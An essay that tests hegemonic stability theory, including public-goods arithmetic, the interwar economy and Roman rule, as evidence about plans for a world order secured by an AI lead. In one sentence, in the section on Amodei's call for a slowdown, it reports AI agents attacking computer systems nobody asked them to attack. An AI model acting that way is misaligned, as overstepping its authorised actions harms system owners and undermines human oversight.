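# Hegemonic stability theory and past eras of dominance as evidence about AI-secured dominance

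## What is the comparison, and why is it made?

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that order and openness among states depend on a single dominant power and weaken when that power declines. Economists and political scientists developed it in the 1970s, mainly from the examples of Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, and writers on the subject often cite Rome as well. They call the dominant power a hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among other states, which remain formally independent. In the theory's optimistic form, the hegemon also pays for benefits that everyone shares, such as safe sea lanes, because it gains enough from them itself.

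Some people now hope for something similar from artificial intelligence. They imagine one state or coalition getting so far ahead in AI that no rival can resist it, then using that lead to stop the others' most dangerous projects, especially any careless attempt at superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). Humanity would survive the dangerous years and live afterwards under an order made by the leader. Most of the debate about this hope concerns the technology, but the last step is political. There is historical evidence about that step, because powerful states have made orders before and other people have had to live in them.

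### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world but lost the ground war in 100 hours. The American-led coalition had 292 dead, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this outcome to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He suggests it might even defeat nuclear deterrence, since better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors.

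Aschenbrenner argues that safety depends on the size of the United States' lead. With a two-month lead, the United States would race through the most dangerous stage for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the margin, such as by pausing for six months to check that it can control its systems. He dismisses a treaty between equals as fanciful. In his view, arms control held in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little, whereas a secret crash program in AI might win everything. He concludes that "the free world must prevail" and then enforce safety norms on everyone else. Once its victory is clear, the United States would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety rules.

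The historical evidence for this is uneven. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead wins battles, but a poor guide to what happens afterward. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and when the United States removed him in 2003, it faced years of insurgency. The nuclear precedent is even weaker. Aschenbrenner calls American-backed nonproliferation the only path anyone has shown to work, but the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, nearly two decades after the first Soviet bomb. It was a bargain between rivals who could destroy each other, rather like the treaty he thinks is impossible for AI. He also concedes that a state falling behind would have a strong motive to attack the leader's data centers before the gap became permanent.

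Aschenbrenner has since founded a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion. Fortune reported that its investors credit his essays with unusual foresight, while some critics found them well packaged and well timed but not especially novel. His political position seems unchanged. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's May 2026 review of the forecasts, still described the stakes as those Aschenbrenner had named in a 2024 interview, among them "what the world order for the next century will be".

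In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, deny advanced chips to its adversaries and gain a clear advantage, at least temporarily. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until even the holdouts found it better to join. If the advantage lasted, the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a peer. Arena Magazine read the essay as a vision of perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark reported that some people use the word "hegemony" for the strategy in private. Tegmark thinks the strategy is a delusion because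 only the machines would win such a race.

Amodei's reasons for wanting a lead have stayed fairly constant. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for each to keep pushing ahead. Maginative, in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, reported his view that China's access to chips would decide whether the world became "bipolar" in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added an argument against a balance of power itself. He warned that several AI-armed blocs might deter one another while each crushed dissent at home, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also argued that the leader may gain a permanent advantage, since each generation of AI helps build the next. In his view, a democratic coalition with the advantage could both defend itself and contain the autocracies.

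Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that tighter chip controls and measures against "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a rival's) might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the paper's favorable scenario, this lead attracts allies, who strengthen it, and a "democracy-led international order" guides the world through the transition. Hegemonic stability theorists wrote something close to this about Britain, with naval power in place of computing power.

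Then, in the fall, Amodei called for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits on the pace agreed among democracies, then whatever coordination is possible with authoritarian governments. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He backs safety talks with China alongside export controls. The lead that in 2024 might have founded a lasting order now has the more modest use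 of giving democracies time to slow down.

Writers disagree about whether the American lead over China is large enough to allow a slowdown for safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause first, try hard for a deal with China, and go back to competing only if Beijing refuses. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried, because the real American edge is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. The two arguments partly address different questions. Parrack's ratio bears on how much ground the United States would lose by slowing down, while Lifland's objection is about how long the safety work takes. More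 chips would shorten that work only if AI can do much of it, and Lifland does not expect AI's help to be enough within a year or two.

Bauschard's more basic objection is that it is unclear what the leading country leads in. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and doing better on a benchmark is not the same as being able to dominate anyone. The think tank RAND seems to share some of this uncertainty. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it advises the United States to spend now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows which strategy is best.

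### From unipolarity to empire

These arguments use "hegemony", "unipolarity" and "empire" almost interchangeably, though the terms refer to quite different amounts of control. The starting point is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. Unipolarity is a system of independent states with only one great power. The term describes how power is distributed, not how the strongest state uses it. A hegemon uses its power to set and enforce rules between states, while an empire also governs inside them. The political scientist Michael Doyle drew this distinction in *Empires* (1986), where a hegemon controls other states' foreign policy and an empire controls their domestic politics too. Empire is thus a form of hierarchy, an arrangement in which one actor can command the others, and a world government would be the complete form of hierarchy.

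Rome belongs near the top of the scale. It taxed its provinces, garrisoned them and sent them governors, though the client kings on its borders kept some independence. Britain belongs at two points on the scale. It ruled India and its other colonies as an empire, but among the European powers it was at most a hegemon at sea and in trade, and the system was never unipolar, since several of its neighbors had larger armies. The United States after 1945 was mostly a hegemon. It led allies who governed themselves, and it had the Soviet Union as a rival until 1991 and no equal for some time afterwards. In weaker countries it sometimes acted much more like an empire, helping to overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, among others.

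Advocates of AI-secured dominance, a world order kept by one actor through a decisive lead in AI, differ on where they would place it on this scale. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference describes a hegemon. Yet to stop a secret AI project, the leader would have to know what happens in other countries' data centers and be able to shut them down, so it would need control over this one part of their domestic affairs. Amodei's coalition would interfere more, since it aims to limit the autocracies' "AI totalitarian abuses", which include how a government treats its own citizens.

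The usual terms for the most extreme forms of dominance come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to solve the major problems of global coordination. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton results if the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it to dominate the world and makes that domination last. A hegemon is less powerful than a singleton, because other states can still refuse its demands, arm against it or outlast it. Rome never conquered Persia, Britain could not have occupied the continent of Europe, and the United States had a nuclear monopoly for only four years.

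### Why survival does not settle the matter

Even if the leader wins, the dangerous projects stop, and nobody goes extinct, people could still be living under a tyranny that nothing can remove. Bostrom counts such an outcome as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Aschenbrenner describes how a robotic army and police, built to obey one ruler perfectly, could end the coups and revolutions that have so far kept dictatorships from lasting forever. He has the Chinese Communist Party in mind, but obedient machines would serve any commander, and he admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist.

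Amodei also admits that democracies' safeguards rest partly on how many people must cooperate before a government can turn its army or intelligence services on its own citizens, and that AI reduces this number. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and his main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". A critic in Current Affairs finds this much too trusting, because the scheme divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies and then arms the American military regardless of who commands it.

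So the case for a lead needs a premise about conduct: a power that nobody can challenge will keep its promises and treat weaker peoples tolerably. Nobody can test that in advance. The nearest evidence is the behavior of earlier dominant powers, imperfect as it is, because all of them needed soldiers, taxpayers and allies who could refuse. Four tests, the same for every era, make the record easier to compare:

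1. Peace. Count wars and deaths in war relative to population, including the wars that the dominant power itself started.
2. Public goods, meaning benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one user's enjoyment does not reduce. Look at piracy, for example, or the stability of money, and at who paid.
3. Abuse of the weak. Add up the deaths from conquest and avoidable famine, the people enslaved, the tribute taken and the governments overthrown.
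4. Backlash or breakdown. Record revolts, hostile alliances and rivals' military spending, then how long the order lasted and how violently it ended.

These figures mean little on their own. We have to compare a peaceful century under a dominant power with the centuries before and after it, or with regions outside that power's reach, and even then something else may have caused the peace. The British and American cases also can't do much to confirm the theory, because its founders built it largely from them. Rome, the nuclear monopoly and the longer run of world history are fairer tests.

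## Why would a dominant power supply public goods?

A navy that clears the sea of pirates protects every merchant ship, including those of countries that paid nothing toward it. Most governments would therefore prefer that another country pay. According to hegemonic stability theory, a single state will pay for the navy if it is so large that its own benefit exceeds the entire cost.

### The arithmetic of paying alone

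The argument comes from the economist Olson (1965), whose *The Logic of Collective Action* was mainly about trade unions and lobbies. Olson argued that people in a large group usually won't act on a common interest, contrary to what social scientists had generally assumed. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution, gets only a small share of the resulting benefit, and enjoys whatever the others provide anyway. So each waits for the others to contribute, which economists call free riding. Olson's best evidence is the state. Governments can draw on patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and they supply law and order that everyone needs, yet every major state in modern history has had to tax because none could fund itself through voluntary donations. States themselves are in a condition of anarchy, with no government above them that can tax them.

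The exception is a small group whose members differ greatly in size. Let V be the value of a public good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. A member that buys the good alone gains F × V and pays C, so buying makes sense when F × V is greater than C, or equivalently when F is greater than C/V.

Suppose a good costs 100 and yields 300 in total, so that C/V is one-third. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 120, so it comes out 20 ahead even if it pays the full cost itself. The other states together receive 180 and pay nothing. If the largest state's share is only 30%, it would gain only 90, so no state will buy the good alone, even though it is still worth three times its cost.

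Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by paying the whole cost of the public good. In an "intermediate" group no member would, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing, and the outcome depends on bargaining. A "latent" group is too large for anyone to notice who contributes, and its members contribute only if somebody punishes or rewards them individually. Hegemonic stability theory treats a world with a hegemon as a privileged group.

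Even a privileged group gets less of a public good than would be best for it. The lone payer buys only until its own share of the next unit's benefit equals that unit's cost. If a second installment would cost another 50 and yield another 120, the state with 40% of the benefit would receive only 48 of that and would not buy it, although the group would be 70 better off. The small states also pay too little for what they get. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it helps explain why large countries carry so much of the burden of NATO and the United Nations. A large state gains little by threatening to stop paying, because it would lose more than any of the states it was threatening.

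### The missing stabilizer of the 1930s

The economist Charles Kindleberger applied this reasoning to the world economy in his 1973 book *The World in Depression*. According to *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008), he drew more on experience than on theory. He had lived through the Depression, and at the State Department in 1947 he helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for rebuilding Europe. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer" to do three jobs that nobody else will do in bad times.

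The stabilizer keeps its market open to goods that other countries cannot sell elsewhere, so that they can keep earning the money to pay their debts. It maintains long-term lending abroad when private lenders lose confidence, and it lends quickly to banks and governments that run out of cash in a panic. This emergency lending matters because panics spread, as Kindleberger describes in *The Lessons of History*. A central bank raises interest rates to defend its currency, which causes businesses and banks to fail. The central bank then devalues, and investors turn on the next currency that has not yet fallen. *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1976), traces the abandonment of gold from Uruguay in April 1929, through Britain in September 1931 and the United States in 1933, to France in 1936.

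Kindleberger thought Britain had done these jobs before 1914 but was no longer able to, and that the United States was able but unwilling. *The End of Global Capital Flows During the Great Depression* (2016) shows some of Britain's weakness. Britain still lent abroad in the 1920s, but mostly to its Empire and Dominions. The Bank for International Settlements estimated that it also owed about $1.9 billion in short-term debt in 1930. The United States owed more, $2.7 billion, though Britain's position was worse if only banks' debts are counted. A country that lends for years with money its depositors can withdraw at any time is badly placed to rescue others in a panic.

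The United States often failed to supply public goods between the wars. Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930 with the Smoot-Hawley Act. Washington refused to link the war debts that Britain and France owed it to the reparations that Germany owed them. American lending abroad shrank in the late 1920s, just when borrowers needed it. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold shortly before a London conference meant to stabilize the world's currencies.

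The idea that Britain was unable to lead and America was unwilling is a little too simple. Krasner doubts that the United States was big enough to lead. Its shares of world trade and investment were 26% and 55% larger than those of the next state, while Britain's in the late nineteenth century had been about 100% larger. Kirkus Reviews (1973), summarizing Kindleberger's book, reported that Britain "turned away from a leading world role" in the early 1930s to cultivate the Commonwealth and manage its own currency, which sounds as much like a choice as an inability. A rich lender who helped everyone stay on gold might also have prolonged the Depression, since countries that left gold early generally recovered sooner than those that stayed on it. In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), Kindleberger himself listed the growth of economic knowledge beside American leadership as a possible reason for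 the better policies after the Second World War.

Domestic politics explains much of the United States' unwillingness to open its trade in the 1920s. Krasner points out that congressional committees set American tariffs, that almost any industry could get a hearing from them, and that when industries' demands conflicted, the committees raised protection for everyone. A century of tariffs had also built up the industries that wanted more of them. Olson's arithmetic treats the supplier of a public good as a single actor who compares its gain with its cost. The United States as a whole stood to gain from openness in the 1920s, but the people who would have gained did not write the tariffs. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 gave the president more of the power to set them. By 1945, bilateral treaties with 27 countries had cut rates by an average of 44% on nearly two-thirds of dutiable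 goods.

### Openness, rules and decline

Kindleberger thought of leadership as a responsibility. Krasner and another political scientist, Robert Gilpin, explained it as the pursuit of national interest.

Krasner assumes that states want income, growth, social stability and political power, and asks how open trade affects each in countries of different sizes. Every country's income rises, and small countries gain most because they cannot make everything efficiently at home. Stability suffers because imports put people out of work, but it suffers less in a large, advanced country, where trade is a small part of the economy and skilled workers change jobs more easily. Such a country also gains power from openness, because it would lose little if trade stopped and so can threaten to stop it. Openness also helps it grow for as long as it keeps its technological lead.

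A rising hegemon therefore has good reasons to want open trade. Small states usually go along, because they gain so much income and have little power to lose. Medium-sized states are harder to predict, and the hegemon may have to persuade them. It can offer access to its own market, withhold aid, or undercut their exports in other countries. It can also use force, though Krasner thinks force is an inefficient way to change any state's economic policy and is unlikely to be used against medium-sized states. He thinks trade would probably also be open without a hegemon in a world of many small, highly developed states, if they could agree on a currency to trade in.

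Krasner then compared the theory with six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, measuring openness by tariffs, by the ratio of trade to national income, and by how far trade stayed inside regional blocs. The theory explained three of the periods but did not fully explain 1900 to 1913, the years between the wars, or the years after 1960. To account for these, Krasner added delays to the theory. He argued that governments keep a trade policy until some disaster discredits it, because the policy enriches people who then defend it, such as the bankers of the City of London. This is plausible, but he does not say how long a delay should last, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

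Gilpin's version covered more of politics. As Cohen summarizes it, *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that the strongest states build an order to serve their own interests, and that this order lasts until a rising state expects to gain more from changing the rules than it would lose in the attempt. Gilpin expected every hegemon to reach that point eventually, as its position becomes more expensive to maintain and other states catch up. Openness probably speeds this up because, as Krasner noted, it gives competitors the knowledge to develop their own industries. Power transition theorists consider the years when a challenger draws level with the hegemon the most dangerous. By 1987 Gilpin was asking whether the liberal world economy would collapse as American leadership eroded.

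Robert Keohane, a political scientist who did not accept the theory, named it in 1980. He summarized it as the claim that dominance by a single country is the best condition for strong international regimes, meaning fairly precise rules that states mostly obey. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) described it as American political scientists' leading approach to economic relations since 1945 between the advanced capitalist countries.

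### Who pays?

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) distinguished a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. The two have different implications for who gains.

In the benevolent strand, the hegemon pays for the public good. In the first case of the example, the state with 40% spends 100 to gain 120 while everyone else receives 180 for nothing, so if anyone is being exploited, it is the hegemon.

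In the coercive strand of the theory, the hegemon makes the others pay. Suppose order costs 100 to provide and is worth 120 to the hegemon and 180 to the others. If the hegemon collects contributions in proportion to benefits, it pays 40 and the others pay 60, leaving it 80 ahead and them 120 ahead. This looks much like ordinary taxation. But the hegemon could instead charge the others 150, spend 100 on order and keep 50, and they would still be 30 better off than without order. If it charged them more than 180, they would be better off without order, and the payments would be tribute.

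Coercion also removes the need for the supplier to have a large stake in the good, which Olson's argument depends on. A state that receives only 10% of the benefit can still supply the good if it has the military strength to make other states pay for it. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* treats both of Snidal's strands as forms of hierarchical rule, and the coercive hegemon does come close to being a government.

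Both strands predict order under a hegemon, so we can't infer from the order alone how weaker states fare in it. We also have to look at who pays for it. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's proposals for AI draw on both strands, since each combines shared benefits with military superiority.

### A small group instead of a hegemon

Snidal found that both strands must assume that the goods at issue are public and that states cannot act collectively. The second assumption is doubtful when only a few states matter.

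The state that receives 30% of the benefit will not pay 100 for a gain of 90. If a partner receives 15%, the two together gain 135 and can pay jointly. The larger would pay at most 90 and the smaller at most 45, so both gain if the larger pays between 55 and 90 and the smaller pays the rest. When the largest state received 40%, the partner could safely pay nothing. Now the partner has a reason to contribute, because if it refused it would lose the good, which is worth 45 to it.

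If the two divide the cost in proportion to their benefits, the larger pays about 67 and comes out 23 ahead, slightly more than the 20 it cleared as a hegemon. The pair may also buy more, because the second installment, which costs 50 and would have brought the hegemon only 48, brings the two of them 54. The hegemon could have looked for a partner too, but a partner is easier to recruit once everyone knows that the largest state cannot pay alone. Snidal's formal models also suggest that after a hegemon declines, the states together may end up better off than at the height of its power, with a preferable distribution too. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, considered Snidal's defense of this conclusion ill-founded, but built a model that supported it better.

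Small groups have trouble bargaining. In the example, the partners have a surplus of 35 to divide, and each can hold out for more of it. If there is a second small state with 15%, the large state needs only one of the two to contribute, and each would prefer that the other did. Olson called the outcome in such groups indeterminate. Gowa (1989) emphasizes this problem in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, arguing that critics dismissed the theory too quickly. States have to guess how others will respond to their actions, and often cannot tell what the others are doing. A hegemon that pays by itself avoids most of these problems.

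Small groups of states sometimes supply public goods together. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers replaced the United States as the hegemon of the world economy in the mid-1970s. Kindleberger and Bernstein (2000), in *The International Lender of Last Resort*, find that emergency lending has usually come from the leading financial center of the day, but often with assistance from other countries, which does not fully fit Kindleberger's idea of "one stabilizer".

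### The temptation of the optimal tariff

The political scientist John Conybeare challenged the other assumption, that the goods are public. A country can open its market to one state and shut it to another, so free trade is not a public good in the way that a sea without pirates is. A large state may also do better without free trade. When it taxes imports, it buys less, and because it is a major customer, foreign sellers have to lower their prices, so they end up paying part of the tax.

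The size that was supposed to make the hegemon a champion of free trade also gives it a motive to tax trade. Suppose a large country imports 100 tons of a good at $10 a ton, then imposes a tariff of $2 a ton. Foreign sellers cut their price to $9 to keep the market, buyers in the country pay $11, and imports fall to 90 tons. The treasury collects $180. Buyers lose $90 on the tons they still import and about $5 on those they give up, so the country gains $85. Foreigners lose about $95, so the world as a whole loses $10. Economists call the rate that brings the country the greatest gain its optimal tariff. A small country cannot gain this way, because foreign sellers would not lower their prices to keep its business.

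The economist Harry Johnson showed in the 1950s that when states' market power is unequal enough, one of them can be better off with tariffs than under free trade, even after every state has retaliated.

Gowa replies that a hegemon that looks ahead may decide not to impose the tariff. A dominant firm sometimes sets its price below the most profitable level to deter competitors from entering the market. A hegemon might likewise hold back to keep smaller countries from banding together or finding other customers. Gowa acknowledges that this comparison does not easily explain why the United States encouraged the founding of the European Economic Community, the kind of bloc that a cautious hegemon should have wanted to prevent. Gowa answers that the bloc was coming anyway, and that by supporting it early Washington could demand good treatment for American companies.

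Britain may also have given up little by choosing free trade. Gowa cites an estimate by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey that the loss, compared with an optimal tariff, was at most 4% of national income. Douglas Irwin put the loss at about 0.5% in the very short run, and calculated that Britain gained overall after counting the foreign tariff cuts its example encouraged. If Irwin is right, Britain is a poor example of a dominant power making a sacrifice or facing a strong temptation to stop.

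Gowa's own main objection is that the theory neglects how anarchy affects trade. Trade makes both partners richer, and a richer partner can buy more weapons. A hegemon therefore has a reason to open its market to allies and close it to enemies, as the United States did during the Cold War. Excluded countries then get few of the benefits that the order's supporters describe as available to all.

### Cooperation without a hegemon

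In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline. He said the idea grew out of a talk by Kindleberger on transaction costs, the burden of finding partners, negotiating with them and checking that they keep their word. Keohane assumed, as his opponents did, that states are selfish, but he argued that they would still want institutions because institutions make agreements easier to negotiate and cheating easier to detect. Creating an institution is harder than maintaining one, so rules that a hegemon sponsored may outlast its dominance.

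The earlier example shows why the speed of detection matters. The partner with 15% pays about 33 a year for a good worth 45 to it, a net gain of about 12. If it skips a payment, it saves 33. Suppose the other state finds out within a year and ends the arrangement. The partner then loses 12 every year, and after about three years its losses exceed what it saved. If the other state needs two years to find out, the partner saves 67, and its losses take nearly six years to exceed that. An inspection system that halves the delay can hold the agreement together even if no state is strong enough to punish cheating by force. John Ikenberry later added that institutions may also restrain the leading state.

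This works less well when a single act of cheating would be decisive, because there may be no later years in which to lose the 12. Trade agreements seldom have that problem, but Aschenbrenner's case against an AI treaty depends on it.

History provides a weaker test of Keohane's argument than one might expect, because American hegemony did not end. The American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later, and most specialists, including Keohane, thought that hegemony was over. As Cohen relates, Susan Strange of the rival British school called the lost hegemony a myth. The decline was mostly due to Europe and Japan recovering from the war, and it had leveled off by the end of the 1980s. In 2000 Keohane conceded that he should have listened to Strange. Because the United States remained dominant throughout the 1970s and 1980s, the cooperation of those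 decades does not show whether states need a hegemon.

### Which parts survive

The strong claim, that a hegemon is both necessary and sufficient for a stable and open economy, has not held up. A hegemon is not necessary even by the theory's own logic, because two or three states can pass Olson's threshold together. The interwar United States is evidence that a hegemon is not sufficient, unless it was not yet a hegemon, in which case it is hard to say in advance which states are. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen compared the creation, operation and collapse of three monetary systems: the classical gold standard, the interwar system and the one set up at Bretton Woods in 1944. Cohen reports that Eichengreen found evidence both for and against the theory, and that dominance appeared neither necessary nor sufficient.

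A weaker claim still holds, which is that a state receiving a very large share of a common benefit will often pay for it without waiting for others, and will act faster than a committee could. The best example is Kindleberger's third job, lending in a crisis. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent dollars to other central banks through "swap lines", taking their currency in exchange. INET's *Charles Kindleberger, the Dollar System and Financial Crises* describes these lines as a possible instrument for an international lender of last resort. Speed is essential in a panic, and only the Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as a panic requires. Everyone benefits when the panic ends, but the good is only partly public because the Federal Reserve chooses which central banks get a line.

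The political scientist David Lake, whose 1993 review largely ended the debate, thought the theory's lasting insight was that an open world economy depends on political foundations. That seems right, though it is much weaker than the theory's original claim.

The weaker claim is also limited to benefits in which the hegemon itself has a large share, which matters for any plan to rely on a dominant power. By this reasoning, Britain had strong reason to suppress piracy on routes that its own merchants used, but much less reason to pay for famine relief in one of its colonies, where nearly all the benefit would go to people who had no say in Britain's budget.

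## Did Roman rule bring peace and prosperity to the ruled?

The Pax Romana, or Roman peace, was about two centuries of relative order around the Mediterranean. Historians usually date it from 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, to the death of Marcus Aurelius in AD 180. *Income Level and Income Inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean Region* (Milanovic 2019) cites estimates of 50 to 60 million people in the empire at the start of the first century AD and 200 to 300 million in the world. By those estimates, roughly one person in five lived under Roman rule.

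Rome governed its subjects with surprisingly few soldiers nearby. Its army of 300,000 to 400,000 men stood mostly near the frontiers, along the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates. The Jewish historian Josephus has a speaker say that 1,200 soldiers were enough to hold Gaul. Councils of local landowners in about 2,000 cities handled most daily government, including collecting taxes and keeping order. In return, Rome backed them against anyone who threatened their position, and they could hope for Roman citizenship and a career. Governors toured their provinces to hear serious cases, and provincials could prosecute a corrupt governor in Rome afterwards, although his judges were his fellow senators.

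The central government was cheap by modern standards. *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009) estimates that it spent about 5% of the empire's output. Provincials paid a larger share of their output than this, because Italy was exempt from the main taxes and tax collectors took a cut for themselves.

### Peace inside the frontiers

The historian Ian Morris makes the strongest case for Roman rule in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014). He argues that conquest, however brutal, created larger states, whose rulers had a selfish reason to stop their subjects from killing one another: killings reduced the taxes they could collect. Olson had made a similar point in his later work, comparing such a ruler to a "stationary bandit" who robs the same people every year and therefore wants them to prosper. Morris estimates that violence killed 10 to 20% of people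 in Stone Age societies but only about 2 to 5% in ancient empires such as Rome. He thinks the figure rose again to between 5 and 10% after those empires broke up.

If Morris is even roughly right, the peace may have saved more lives than the conquest took, though the people killed in the conquest did not benefit. Suppose a conquest killed a tenth of a people, and the share who died by violence then fell from 10% to 4%. Each later generation would lose six fewer people in every hundred to violence, so the lives saved would equal the deaths in the conquest after about two generations, and the Pax Romana lasted six or seven.

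Morris's numbers are guesses, because nobody counted murders in Roman provinces. The Stone Age is also a poor baseline for Gaul or Greece just before the Romans conquered them. Still, many cities in the interior had no serious fortifications. Rome itself had long outgrown its old walls and built no new ones until the 270s, after decades of civil war and invasion.

Roman rule was relatively peaceful for Rome's own subjects for two centuries, but Rome kept attacking its neighbors. Augustus boasted that the gates of the temple of Janus, which the Romans closed only when they were at peace everywhere, had closed three times under his leadership and only twice before him. Yet Claudius invaded Britain in AD 43, and Trajan later conquered Dacia, in modern Romania, and briefly Mesopotamia.

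### Safe seas and more trade

The clearest Roman public good was the suppression of piracy. In 67 BC the Romans gave the general Pompey command of the whole Mediterranean. He divided it into districts, swept it from west to east in about three months, and settled many of the captured pirates on farmland. Augustus later set up permanent fleets, and large-scale piracy stayed rare for more than two centuries.

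This fits Olson's argument well, since the city of Rome depended on imported grain and had more to gain from a safe sea than anyone else. But Rome had also helped create the piracy. In the 160s BC it made the island of Delos a duty-free port, which ruined the trade of Rhodes, whose navy had policed the eastern Mediterranean. The geographer Strabo wrote that pirates then flourished by selling captives at Delos to meet Roman demand for slaves. Rome tolerated this for decades and gave Pompey his command only when the pirates threatened its food supply.

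Archaeologists have tried to measure the growth of trade by counting shipwrecks, assuming that more voyages mean more wrecks. A. J. Parker's catalog of 1,189 Mediterranean wrecks from before AD 1500 seems to show a large peak under the early empire, but the shape of the peak depends on how one handles vague dates. Parker assigned each wreck to the midpoint of its possible date range, so a wreck dated to between 150 BC and AD 450 would count toward the second century AD. The archaeologist Andrew Wilson (2011) instead gave each century in the range an equal share, and found less than half as many wrecks in the second century as in the first.

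Finds on land show no such collapse in trade. Wilson (2014), in *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies*, suggests that merchants may have switched from clay jars to wooden barrels, which leave less for divers to find, and that better harbors may have prevented some wrecks. Few people have searched the North African coast for wrecks. The wrecks are good evidence of heavy trade in the first century, but they are too unreliable to show how trade changed from one century to the next.

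Lead pollution gives a much more precise record. Roman smelters roasted lead ore to extract silver, and the wind carried some of the fumes to Greenland, where snow buried them. Earlier studies had only 18 ice samples for 1100 BC to AD 800. For *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018), McConnell, Wilson and colleagues melted 423 meters of ice core continuously, giving about 12 readings for each year of the Roman era, and dated the layers to within a year or two. They subtracted the estimated lead from dust and volcanoes, then used a model of the winds to estimate Europe's emissions.

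Emissions fell when war reached the Spanish mines, rose quickly from 17 BC, and stayed high until the 160s, at nearly four times the level of the Roman Republic's last decades. Then the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, struck the empire. Emissions did not begin a major recovery until about 750.

The fourfold rise probably overstates the benefits of Roman rule. The last decades of the Republic are a low baseline because Rome's own wars had disrupted the mines, so part of the rise was recovery from damage the Romans had caused. Much of the increase also came from newly conquered mines in northern Spain and Germany, whose fumes reach Greenland two to five times as readily as those from southern Spain. And silver output is a better measure of how many coins Rome could mint than of how well its subjects ate. Flohr, in *Growth and change*, finds wide agreement that the Roman economy surpassed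 any earlier one in the region. Scholars disagree about whether output rose per person or only because there were more people.

### Who gained?

Scheidel and Friesen estimated how much the empire produced and who received it. They calculated total income in three ways: from what people consumed, from what they earned, and from the ratios between wages, subsistence and output in other pre-industrial economies. They estimated that income in the mid-second century was equivalent to about 50 million tons of wheat for some 70 million people, or about 715 kilograms each. The richest 1.5% of households received 15 to 25% of all income, and the next 10% or so received about as much again. Around 90% of the population lived close to subsistence.

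These shares give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to 0.44, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one household has everything. Britain's was higher in 1801, at 0.59, but a poorer society has less surplus for its elite to take. If each person needs 335 kilograms a year to survive and average income is 715, the elite can take at most 53% of all income before people starve. This limits the Gini coefficient to about 0.52, so Roman inequality was roughly 80% of the possible maximum. Many other pre-modern societies were at a similar level, which suggests that Roman rule was about as extractive as the usual alternatives.

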